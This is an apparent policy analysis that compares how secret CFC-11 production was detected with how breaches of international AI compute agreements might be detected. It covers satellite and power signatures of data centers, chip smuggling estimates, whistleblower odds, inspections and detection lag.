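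Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 67 gigagrams a year. For the bank alone to supply that much, its release rate would have had to rise by more than half, to 6.2 percent, across millions of buildings and appliances worldwide. Demolishing old buildings does release gas, but it is hard to see why demolition would suddenly have increased so much. On these numbers, the unexplained gap is 26 gigagrams, twice the measured rise of 13. Emissions were already suspicious before the rise, because they stayed level while the bank shrank. This fits TEAP's estimate that undisclosed production began in 2007.

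The published studies agree that the bank probably does not explain the rise. Adcock and colleagues considered it unlikely that leakage or exempted uses had grown enough to do so, and Rigby and colleagues attributed the increase from eastern China to new production. TEAP's 2019 task force concluded that the dominant cause was probably newly made CFC-11 in closed-cell foam, according to *A Method for Calculating Offsets to Ozone Depletion and Climate Impacts* by Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues. Estimates of the bank's size are uncertain because they rest partly on old production reports, and a larger bank could account for more of the emissions. The measurements from eastern China make this uncertainty matter less, because an error in the size of the world's bank would not explain why emissions from one region doubled.

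Foam traps most of the CFC-11 used to make it, so measurements of the air miss most of what illegal factories use. If the factories released 4 to 25 percent of their CFC-11 and nothing else leaked, an extra 13 gigagrams of emissions a year would mean they used 52 to 325 gigagrams a year. The upper figure is close to the world's legal peak in the 1980s and is hardly believable. The lower one, which assumes 25 percent was released, falls within TEAP's range of 40 to 70 for 2013 to 2018, so the factories were probably making leaky kinds of foam or handling the gas carelessly. The violation would have been harder to detect if they had released less.

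### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The worldwide mixing that makes CFC-11 easy to detect also makes its source hard to locate, because the signal weakens and spreads out with distance. Rigby and colleagues needed stations near the source, and they had two. Gosan, on the coast of South Korea, belongs to an international network called the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs the other, on the island of Hateruma.

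Both stations take frequent measurements. They record the background level when the wind comes off the open ocean, and the concentration jumps for a few hours or days when the wind comes from an industrial region. Researchers use a weather model to trace where the air has been. Adcock and colleagues, who applied the method to air from Taiwan, released 30,000 simulated particles at the place and time of each sample and traced them backwards through 12 days of weather. Every 15 minutes, the program recorded which particles were within 100 meters of the ground, where they could have picked up emissions. The resulting map, called a footprint, shows which regions could have influenced the sample.

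The remaining step is inverse modeling, in which a computer uses thousands of measurements and the footprint of each to search for the map of emissions that best reproduces the jumps. A region whose air regularly arrives with extra CFC-11 must be emitting it.

Rigby and colleagues calculated that eastern China emitted 13.4 ± 1.7 gigagrams a year in 2014 to 2017, 7.0 ± 3.0 more than in 2008 to 2012. Their two estimates of the global rise over the same period were 17 ± 3 and 11 ± 3 gigagrams a year. Dividing 7 by each gives 41 and 64 percent, roughly the published share of 40 to 60 percent. That range reflects only the choice between the two global figures, and the error of 3.0 on the regional rise makes the real uncertainty about eastern China's share a good deal wider. The method could not determine whether the gas came from one place or several within the two provinces, and it could not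 identify a factory.

Adcock and colleagues checked the result independently with 135 air samples collected in Taiwan between 2014 and 2018, mostly in March and April. They filled steel canisters on the coast and shipped them to a laboratory in England. CFC-11 concentrations averaged 3 percent above the background in Hawaii and reached 272 ppt. Air that had spent more time over East China tended to contain more CFC-11, with a correlation of about 0.5, compared with less than 0.3 for every other region.

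For the amount, they relied on other industrial gases that rose and fell together with CFC-11 and whose Chinese emissions other researchers had already estimated:

*CFC-11 emissions = emissions of the other gas × slope × ratio of molecular weights*

The slope is the number of extra CFC-11 molecules in the samples for each extra molecule of the other gas. This gave 19 ± 5 gigagrams a year for 2014 to 2018, which is 7 ± 5 gigagrams a year more than for 2008 to 2011.

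The Taiwan study is weaker evidence than the Korean and Japanese record. It covers only a few weeks each spring, and about two-thirds of the influence on the sampled air came from over the sea. Any error in the figures for the other gases, some of which come from industry surveys, carries over into its estimate. The region labeled East China also leaves out Hebei. But the study found the same increase using different air samples and a different method of estimating emissions.

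CFC-11 production may leave other chemical evidence. Manufacturers used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 together from carbon tetrachloride, and Dreyfus and colleagues note that a secret producer with no buyer for the CFC-12 would probably let it escape. One team took 27 air samples over Hebei in 2016 and inferred new production of CFC-11, CFC-12 and a third gas, CFC-114. Global estimates of CFC-12 emissions are uncertain by 4 to 10 gigagrams a year, which is too much to confirm new CFC-12 production.

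### The part nobody could place

Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase anywhere else that had long-term, frequent measurements. But in 2019, Rigby told Eos, only some regions, such as the United States, Japan and parts of Europe, had reasonable coverage, while India, South America and Africa had none. The rest of the rise could have come from any region without stations nearby.

The rest may also be smaller than it looks. Both the regional and the global figures have wide error ranges, and Dreyfus and colleagues put eastern China's share at about 60 percent, plus or minus 40, so eastern China could account for the full amount. Probably, though not certainly, someone else was also cheating or some of the gas came from parts of China that the two stations observe poorly.

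Governments have been slow to fill the gaps. The World Meteorological Organization published its final report on the emissions in July 2021 (NOAA, *WMO Releases Final Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, 2021). The parties adopted a decision on improving atmospheric monitoring later that year, and the European Union has funded a pilot project to identify sites for new stations. New stations will take time to become useful. Gosan could reveal a rise after 2012 because it had been measuring before then, but a station that opens today cannot show how much its region emitted ten years ago.

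### Comparing the traces of computing

A training run uses electricity, produces heat, occupies buildings and needs chips, and each of these leaves some evidence. No instrument detects the run itself as a gas detector detects CFC-11. The table compares five candidate traces with CFC-11 on the properties that made the air useful as evidence. The ratings are inferences, based mainly on the detection problems described by Baker and colleagues and in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory.

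| Trace | Unavoidable? | Observable without cooperation? | Distinctive? | Lasting? | Do outsiders already record it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | Yes | Yes, worldwide | Yes, apart from the bank | About 50 years | Since the 1970s |
| Electricity and heat | Yes | Heat in part, electricity only with a utility's help | No | Heat for hours, meter readings for years | Rarely |
| Construction and cooling equipment | At large sites | Yes, by satellite | Above about 10 megawatts | Yes, in image archives | In part |
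| Chip supply records | Yes | Only if the chip makers are abroad and cooperate | Yes for the chips, no for their use | Yes | In part |
| Network traffic | Yes | No | In part | Only if someone records it | No |
| The released model | No, the owner can keep it secret | Once released | In part | Yes | Once released |

Network taps and released models are poor sources because the violator can withhold both. Taps work only inside the data center, so the owner has to agree to them, and a state that has trained a model in violation of an agreement has strong reason not to release it.

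Chip records are better evidence, because a sale leaves invoices and shipping documents with people who have no part in the breach. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that most of the other 4.5 million, which include about 1.1 million in China, could be traced with more work, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch has located facilities that house only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for very large ones. If a violator's own industry makes the chips, the records stay in the violator's country and are no longer independent.

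Electricity, heat and buildings are left as things that an outsider might observe directly.

### How much power a large cluster draws

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt per H100e. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same number of H100e could draw less power. Epoch AI lists the computing equipment at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 946 MW for 1.112 million H100e, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Cooling and other overhead add about 30 percent on average across the 96 sites Epoch covers, which brings the total to 1.1 kilowatts. The computing equipment at Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, needs 1,037 MW for 818,000 H100e, or about 1.65 kilowatts each with the same overhead.

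| Hardware | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100–120 MW | 10–12 MW |
| Chips as at Colossus 2, with cooling | about 110 MW | about 11 MW |
| Chips as at New Carlisle, with cooling | about 165 MW | about 16 MW |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the H100 figures may leave out some of the cooling. But they are of the same order of magnitude, and a large cluster of current chips is still conspicuous.

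A load of 100 MW is big but not unusual in industry. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW continuously. A steel mill that melts a million tonnes of scrap a year averages around 50 MW, but draws it in bursts. American cryptocurrency mines are a closer match because they are also buildings full of chips. The US government has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, an average of 75 MW. The largest reach 500 MW. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would resemble a somewhat large cryptocurrency mine in its electricity use.

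A 10 MW AI cluster would be harder to pick out by its power use, because more facilities draw that much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and most data centers do no AI training. Factories that run around the clock add to the number. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night and AI clusters do not, which helps somewhat, but mines, telephone exchanges and buildings with a lot of refrigeration also use power steadily. The electricity records also belong to utilities, which in the case that matters most would be in the suspected country and would obey its government.

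### Finding data centers from above

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission, and they offer the strongest grounds for optimism about detecting breaches of AI agreements because frontier data centers are far more conspicuous than foam factories. No satellite could have picked out the workshops that used CFC-11, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of chips from overheating are hard to hide. Epoch combines images of the chillers with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. The satellite company SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its heat-sensing images can even show when a site starts running, often before the owner announces it, though this is a sales pitch, not an independent test.

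A satellite image of an unknown data center would also locate it immediately. For CFC-11, scientists first established from air measurements that a breach was happening somewhere, and a year later that much of it was in two provinces, but the measurements never showed which factories were responsible.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how images become less useful as sites get smaller. A site of 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs a large array of cooling towers, yet fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. This is unusual, since only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters in the United States have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site of 1,000 H100e uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, the facility fits into a 12-meter shipping container and its air conditioning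 resembles that of 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The best public evidence for a limit near 10 MW is a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but the test did not involve anyone trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

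Coverage is also limited for now. Epoch's published sites are mostly in the United States, where permits and company announcements help confirm what an image shows. Commercial listings of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch notes that sites under 100 MW often go unreported and could together hold a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A verifier who wanted an equivalent of the CFC-11 record would have to start photographing and cataloging the rest of the world before an agreement came into force. That would be cheap compared with almost any other measure, and the images would still be useful even if nobody looked at them for years.

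The most important limit of satellite images is that even better cameras will not show what happens inside a data center. CFC-11 in the air was evidence of the forbidden act itself, once emissions from the bank were excluded, whereas a data center is a lawful building. Epoch says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that observation from outside can show the broad shape of a country's activities, such as its investment in compute and power, but that states have no reliable way to learn in detail what others are computing. Baker and colleagues likewise class satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

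Under the reference agreement, a satellite could therefore help to find an undeclared site but not an undeclared run at a declared site. Finding such a run would require compute accounting. A finished run also leaves no trace visible from outside. Its heat is gone within hours, whereas most of the CFC-11 released in 2013 is still in the air.

### The threshold decides whether traces are enough

The lower an agreement sets its limit, the smaller the sites a verifier must be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would prohibit runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's) to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a cluster would need to reach each threshold, assuming, as before, that an H100 achieves half its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

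| Threshold | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 years | 8 months | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 63 years | 6 years | 8 months |

To exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, a violator needs about 63,000 H100e, which means a site of roughly 70 MW that satellites would very probably reveal. For 10^26 it needs 6,300, just under the size that Clymer's program could recognize. For 10^24 it needs 63, too few for any image to show. Today's physical traces could thus support an agreement with a very high threshold, while MIRI's threshold would depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on people who disclose what they know. The chance of detecting a breach of the reference agreement depends on the threshold its parties choose.

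This would not stay true for long if algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a government concerned with that ability rather than the number of operations would have to lower a threshold of 10^27 to 10^26 after about two years and to 10^25 after four. By then the sites it was looking for would be too small to stand out. Improvements in hardware would also make them harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in the work that chips do per watt, which over five years would cut the power needed for a given run to about a tenth.

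Spreading a run over several sites would make each site smaller still, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to become affordable for a state willing to pay extra. Harack and colleagues go further, cautiously assuming that dispersed training will lose little efficiency and that algorithms will improve quickly. They still think states could verify rules for data centers within a few years, but their method is to install verification hardware inside the data centers.

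Better algorithms help everyone, including those with the largest clusters, who can use them to train something better still. Governments that mainly fear whoever is furthest ahead can therefore keep watching the biggest sites. Epoch estimates that the largest training run two years from now could use around 2.5 million H100e if current trends continue. At 1.1 kilowatts each, that is about 2,750 MW, seven times what the aluminum smelter draws. Watching the biggest sites does not help governments that fear a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to design a dangerous pathogen, because reaching that level takes less computing power every year, whatever the leaders do.

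Koopmanschap and Barten describe one way to reduce the dependence on physical traces. If every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, the parties would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Like the bank of CFC-11 made before the ban, the chips sold before then would be a lawful stock, spread among many owners and poorly recorded. They would be a problem for less time than the bank, since chips wear out in years and foam leaks for decades. But a violator could put old chips to work, while foam makers could not reuse the gas in old walls.

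## Using field investigators, insiders and leaks

In May 2018, air measurements pointed to East Asia as the likely source of the extra CFC-11 but could not identify any specific factory. By June, EIA had sent the Chinese government a list of Chinese companies in the trade, which its investigators had compiled largely by asking the companies themselves.

### How EIA approached the foam makers

The investigators started with foam makers, the likely customers for CFC-11. China accounts for about 40 percent of the world market for polyurethane foam, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). The investigators searched online business platforms and found 25 companies that made rigid foam or supplied its ingredients. Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs* reported that they posed as buyers. Of the 25, 21 answered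 and 18 said they used CFC-11. Avipsa Mahapatra, who led the work, told the news agency UPI (2018) that the companies were "quite blasé" about it.

Suppliers were especially useful informants. Foam makers mix two liquids. Suppliers sell one of them, the "white agent", with the gas already in it, so a single supplier knew what many foam makers were using.

The companies gave commercial reasons for using CFC-11. One told EIA that HCFC-141b, the main legal substitute, cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne more and was less efficient, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*. TEAP thinks the secret plants made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2013 to 2018. If foam makers used all of it, the price gap saved them only $6 million to $10 million a year in total. They also avoided the cost of converting their equipment.

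The offenders did not worry much about inspections. One factory kept a stock of the legal substitute "just for show". The representative of another said that local officials phoned him before municipal inspections to tell him to shut the factory, and that his workers then hid. Offenders risked confiscation and a fine of 5,000 to 1 million yuan ($750 to $150,000).

If EIA had picked the companies at random, 18 out of 21 (86 percent) would mean that the share in the whole industry was probably between 65 and 95 percent. But it picked companies that advertised online and were willing to answer a stranger, which may have favored careless ones. The companies also had a reason to exaggerate how common the violations were, since it is easier to reassure a customer by saying that everyone else breaks the law too.

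At least one of them did exaggerate, estimating that the market contained ten times as much CFC-11 as HCFC-141b. China's annual production quota for HCFC-141b was just over 60,000 tonnes, according to Caixin. If he were right, CFC-11 use would have been around 600,000 tonnes a year, 50% more than the whole world produced at the peak of legal production. EIA's sources were probably reliable about the CFC-11 they handled themselves, but much less so about the industry as a whole.

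EIA then tested foam from three of the companies, and every sample contained CFC-11. The companies had supplied the samples themselves, according to EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*. The tests therefore confirm that these companies told the truth about their products but do not help establish how much CFC-11 the industry used.

### What the New York Times added

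The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*, published in June 2018, drew partly on EIA's early findings, but its reporters also did their own interviews and found their own documents. They went to Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment. Zhang Wenbo, the owner of a refrigerator factory, told them under his own name that he had chosen the cheaper gas. "Nobody came to check what we were using, so we thought it was OK," he said. During the interview, four officials walked in and ordered the factory closed.

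The documents are stronger evidence than the interviews because Chinese officials and courts produced them before the scandal. Shao Changying, an environmental official in Shandong, wrote in 2017 that the foam industry was still using a large volume of illegal CFC-11. She said the rising price of HCFC-141b had driven some foam makers back to the black market, which supports the suspicion that restrictions on first-generation substitutes were a motive. According to a court verdict, a plant that officials closed in 2012 had made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 11 months and dumped waste that killed fish at nearby farms.

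About 33 to 58 plants of that size, running all year, could have made TEAP's 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes. According to Caixin, the Chinese government later told the UN that it had dealt with 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production between 2010 and mid-2018. Officials must have missed most of the plants, unless some were far larger than the one in the verdict. The national government may not have known the scale of the production, but the 14 cases show that some part of the state knew it was going on.

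Foreigners could have learned this too, because Shao's article appeared in a Chinese trade journal a year before Montzka and colleagues published their finding. An AI agreement could avoid this oversight by paying people to read court rulings, tenders and trade journals in its members' languages. This would cost much less than any of the technical methods.

### Culprits without quantities

Fieldwork identified companies, which the air measurements had not done, but it could not establish a total. EIA used what companies had told it and market data to estimate a figure of 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year for 2012 to 2017. Caixin describes this figure as emissions, while Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* describes it as production. It is probably emissions, because EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) compares the emissions from reported use with the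 rise in the atmosphere and concludes that they explain most of it.

EIA's calculation relies on the same sources who overestimated the size of the black market, so it is not an independent measurement. Its figure is also higher than the 40 to 60 percent of the global rise that Rigby and colleagues later traced to eastern China, though EIA's figure covers the whole country.

The interviews were better evidence of what the gas was used for. NOAA and TEAP assume in their estimates of secret production that most of the gas went into foam, and foam makers' admissions are good evidence that it did.

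China's government could accept evidence of illegal production while disputing EIA's calculations. In June 2018 the environment ministry told the New York Times that it was preparing a response. At the treaty meeting in Vienna in July, Chinese delegates told EIA that they were following up its findings but could not confirm its calculations, according to Dialogue Earth. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* recounts a letter to the *Guardian* in which the Chinese embassy in London said that officials had investigated 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one, cleared 12 and were still looking into six. Officials had also found two plants making CFCs. The ministry said it had zero tolerance for such production.

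The following May, after Rigby and colleagues had published their results, a ministry spokesman said that previous investigations had found no large-scale illegal use. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University who advises policymakers, gave Caixin the most substantial argument for doubting the scale. "Who uses so much illegal CFC-11?" he asked. If a tenth of the gas escapes when companies make foam, he argued, then to emit the extra 7,000 tonnes they would have had to use 70,000 tonnes, more than the entire quota for the legal substitute.

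His calculation depends heavily on the loss rate of a tenth. Makers of spray foam lose about a quarter, and at that rate 7,000 tonnes of emissions would need only 28,000 tonnes of CFC-11. EIA's sources had also said that CFC-11 made up most or all of their production, so it is not absurd to think that illegal use rivalled the legal quota. Still, fieldwork alone could not have answered Hu, because the ministry could treat any number of named factories as isolated cases.

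The government's own inspections found much less than EIA had. Inspectors searched 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 at ten, less than 1 percent. EIA's sample was skewed toward companies that were selling openly, but the inspectors probably undercounted, because companies knew by then that the government was looking and some had been hiding drums from inspectors for years. A buyer asking for a price does not alert companies in this way.

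### Why the companies talked

Most of EIA's informants had something to sell. An illegal product with many small buyers needs advertisements, price quotations and salespeople who answer questions, and an investigator can use all of them. The informants also had little to fear. Mahapatra told Scientific American's *Mystery Solved* that the risks were "very low" and that some businesses had boasted of the warning calls they got before inspections. Green Building Advisor's *China is alleged source of illegal blowing agent* reported that companies repeatedly told her team that everybody else did the same.

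Factory owners were more guarded about exactly where the gas was made, and one said that the producers moved frequently to avoid inspectors. EIA therefore learned a lot about users and dealers but little about the producers, who did the most to cause the breach.

### The market in smuggled chips

The nearest AI equivalent is the trade in smuggled chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China never agreed to these rules, and selling the chips inside the country is legal (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026), so dealers there can advertise as openly as the foam suppliers did. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

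Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates of this total, one based on cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the market inside China.

| | Chips diverted abroad | Chips resold in China |
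|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and press investigations | Reporters' counts of dealers and the sizes of their deals |
| Calculation | Alleged chips, discounted for false claims and failed deliveries, then scaled up for undetected cases | Dealers × chips per dealer, scaled up for chips that bypass dealers |
| Main assumption | Investigators detect about 25 percent of smuggling (range 10–80) | 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year |
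| Median, H100e | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90 percent interval | 180,000–1.6 million | 230,000–2.3 million |

The recorded cases of diversion add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's catalog of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. A ledger of chips would make this kind of check routine. The discrepancy does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

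The detection rate affects the smuggling estimate most and has the weakest basis. Epoch AI drew it partly from tax evasion, where authorities are thought to catch about 25 percent of cases, and from corporate fraud, where the figure is 33 percent. Lowering the rate from 80 percent to 10 percent multiplies the estimated smuggling by eight. Epoch AI accepts that it cannot tell from the evidence which rate is right.

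The agreement between the two estimates is only moderately reassuring because they are not independent. They share several cases and may count some of the same chips. Averaging them also narrows the interval, as Epoch AI notes. Even so, the top of the interval is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about 2.2 times for TEAP's range for all secret CFC-11 production from 2007 to 2019 (320,000 to 700,000 tonnes). Scientists had measured total CFC-11 emissions before anyone looked for the factories, but Epoch AI has to infer the total for chips from the smugglers who were caught.

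The estimate would also be of limited use for finding a secret training run. It does not show where the chips are, who uses them, or whether they are in a few large clusters or hundreds of small ones. It leaves out Chinese customers who rent chips abroad, a practice US rules generally permit. Its interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, about 400 times the 3,200 H100e that could reach the EU threshold in 90 days, but dealers who sell a few dozen chips at a time are not supplying a run of that size.

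A site visit can fail to stop smuggling even when the seller requires it. In one case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment properly installed. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled, and its database excludes attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently did not stop the deal.

### How likely an insider is to report

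An investigator cannot pose as a customer of an undeclared training run, because it has none. The people who know about the run are its staff. Baker and colleagues include three methods that depend on people among their six layers of verification: whistleblower programs, interviews with AI staff, and national intelligence. They also warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse.

A simple formula shows why whistleblowers look promising. Suppose that *n* people know about a breach and that each has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − *p*. If everyone decides independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

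*chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Chance that one person reports in a year | 50 people know | 200 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The chance of a report also grows with time. If 200 people each have a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report rises from 18 percent in one year to 45 percent over three. But nobody appears to have measured *p* for AI workers, and the table shows that the result depends almost entirely on it.

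The formula also overstates the chance of a report, because colleagues do not decide independently. They work for the same employer, hear the same justification and face the same punishment. A government that wants secrecy can lower *p* for all of them at once by choosing loyal staff or threatening the family of anyone who talks.

Suppose a project has 1,000 staff. There is a 30 percent chance that they are ordinary employees, each with a 1-in-100 chance of reporting in a year, and a 70 percent chance that the government has screened or threatened them, which reduces each person's chance to 1 in 100,000. At least one report within the year is almost certain in the first case and has a 1 percent chance in the second, so the overall chance is 31 percent. Putting the average value of *p* (about 1 in 330) into the formula would give 95 percent. Tripling the staff to 3,000 would raise the correct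 figure only to 32 percent, because the outcome depends mainly on which kind of workforce the project has.

Thousands of foam workers, dealers and local officials must have known about the illegal CFC-11, but no insider appears to have alerted the Ozone Secretariat before the scientists did. Many had no reason to, and some may never have heard of the Secretariat. Yet people were far more willing to answer a question than to volunteer a report. When EIA investigators posed as buyers, 18 of the 25 companies they contacted admitted using the gas. If each company independently had a 72 percent chance of admitting it, three inquiries would have produced at least one admission 98 percent of the time.

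Routine, private interviews with randomly chosen staff give employees a chance to talk without being singled out. An employee who wants to protect a secret project has to lie, which is harder than saying nothing. But inspectors need an honest staff list, and a government could leave off the people working on the project. It could also coach staff before the interviews and question them afterwards.

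The reference agreement would create another difficulty, because a large run breaches it by being undeclared. An engineer could work on such a run for months believing that the company had declared it, so *n* would be the number of people who knew whether it had, perhaps a dozen. The secretariat could give each declared run a registration number, and national law could require companies to show it to everyone who works on the run. Nearly everyone working on an undeclared run would then be a potential whistleblower. Neither Daley nor the MIRI team appears to have proposed this.

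More reports also mean more false ones. If 100,000 people worked at covered data centers and one in 10,000 made a mistaken or malicious report each year, the secretariat would receive ten false reports a year, possibly more than the true ones. It would need a way to check the reports it received.

### Inspections on demand and secret intelligence

In a challenge inspection, one party demands a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. The MIRI team's draft agreement includes such inspections, and Daley's managed access is a milder version. They are the natural way to follow up a whistleblower's report.

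Chips should be harder to hide from inspectors than CFC-11 was. Workers can move drums out of sight after a phone call, but removing thousands of servers and their cooling equipment would take days and leave an obviously empty hall. Finding the chips would be enough to prove a breach of MIRI's limit on possession. Proving a breach of the reference agreement would also require evidence of what the chips had computed, and an operator can delete files before an inspector arrives. The agreement's requirement to keep tamper-evident records helps, since missing records would themselves be a violation.

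Foreign inspectors cannot enter a country without its government's knowledge, so a government involved in the breach always gets some warning. It can also refuse them entry, and the other parties then have to decide whether the refusal is proof of a breach. Governments have been reluctant to demand inspections even when they have the right. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member appears to have requested one.

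States can gather intelligence without the permission of the country being watched. Their spies and intercepted messages might reveal an undeclared run that no satellite could distinguish from lawful work, and interception depends less on employees being willing to leak. The MIRI team proposes that members share such information with the body that runs the agreement.

Intelligence is more useful for choosing which site to inspect than for convincing a third country to act. China's ministry called the CFC-11 results uncertain even though Rigby and colleagues had published their methods and four research groups had run separate models. An intelligence agency would usually refuse to publish its evidence because that could expose the source, so the accused government could deny the accusation more easily. Members without strong intelligence services would also have to trust those that have them,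 and in the reference agreement each of the two members would be judging its main rival.

### Where investigators could work

Independent investigators would do best against a company that was deceiving its own government in a country with a free press. Employees there can talk to reporters, courts publish their rulings, and contractors and utilities keep records. Investigators could also work, at greater risk, among chip dealers, including those in China, for as long as the trade remains legal or local officials tolerate it. Most of the evidence in Epoch AI's estimate came from independent investigators and from prosecutors.

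A secret state project would be much harder to penetrate than the foam companies EIA investigated, which were of little interest to security services. A government hiding a large training run would probably classify it, and an investigator who approached the staff might be charged with espionage. The reference agreement has to work in both China and the United States, and an American engineer who disclosed a classified project could also go to prison.

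Even a state project needs suppliers of chips, transformers and cooling equipment, and some of them may be abroad or have other customers. These suppliers are outsiders' best source of information, but they can reveal only that someone is building a large site, which may be lawful. Learning that an undeclared run was taking place there would probably require a defector or an intelligence service.

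## How long a breach stays hidden and how long is too long

Detection lag is the time from the start of a breach to the point where others have evidence they will act on. For CFC-11 it was about six years. Emissions began to rise after 2012, Montzka and colleagues published their finding in May 2018, and Rigby and colleagues traced much of the gas to eastern China in May 2019. If TEAP is right that undisclosed production began in 2007, the lag was eleven or twelve years. A developer with enough chips can train a very large AI model in weeks, so with a lag near six years, others would usually discover a secret run long after it had finished. People who study AI agreements disagree about how much that delay would matter.

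### Where the six years went

Some of the delay came from the way the gas behaves and some from the way institutions work.

| Stage | When | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Secret production grows and some of the gas escapes | From about 2012 | Physical: foam traps most of the gas |
| The concentration in the air falls more slowly than expected | From about 2013 | Physical: a small change in a large total |
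| Scientists collect enough data to exclude other causes | Until the end of 2016 | Physical for global data, avoidable with regional data |
| Analysis, review and publication | May 2018 | Institutional |
| Attribution to companies, then to a region | June 2018 and May 2019 | Mostly institutional |

Nothing could have made the signal in the atmosphere clear any sooner, because the gas that escaped from the factories slowed the yearly decline in concentration by only about half a part per trillion. Montzka's team had noticed something odd well before 2018, though. In 2016 it asked in the title of a conference talk whether the uneven decline of CFC-11 was a setback for the ozone layer or only a variation in how the atmosphere moves and destroys the gas.

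A rough calculation shows why the team could not answer at once. Suppose natural variation shifts a single year's emissions estimate by about 10 gigagrams, as a 9 percent change in the rate of destruction would. If the variation is random, an average over *n* years has an error of 10 ÷ √*n* gigagrams. Scientists usually want an effect to be at least twice its error, so detecting a rise of 13 gigagrams takes three years of data. Montzka and colleagues averaged the three years from 2014 to 2016. Even three years may be too few, because a shift in circulation can last several years, and then averaging does not remove its effect.

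The last of those three years ended 16 months before the paper came out. Peer review and extra simulations take time, and they are worth having when the conclusion is that somebody is probably breaking a treaty. But a standing body that checked the figures every year could have sent governments a preliminary warning in early 2017.

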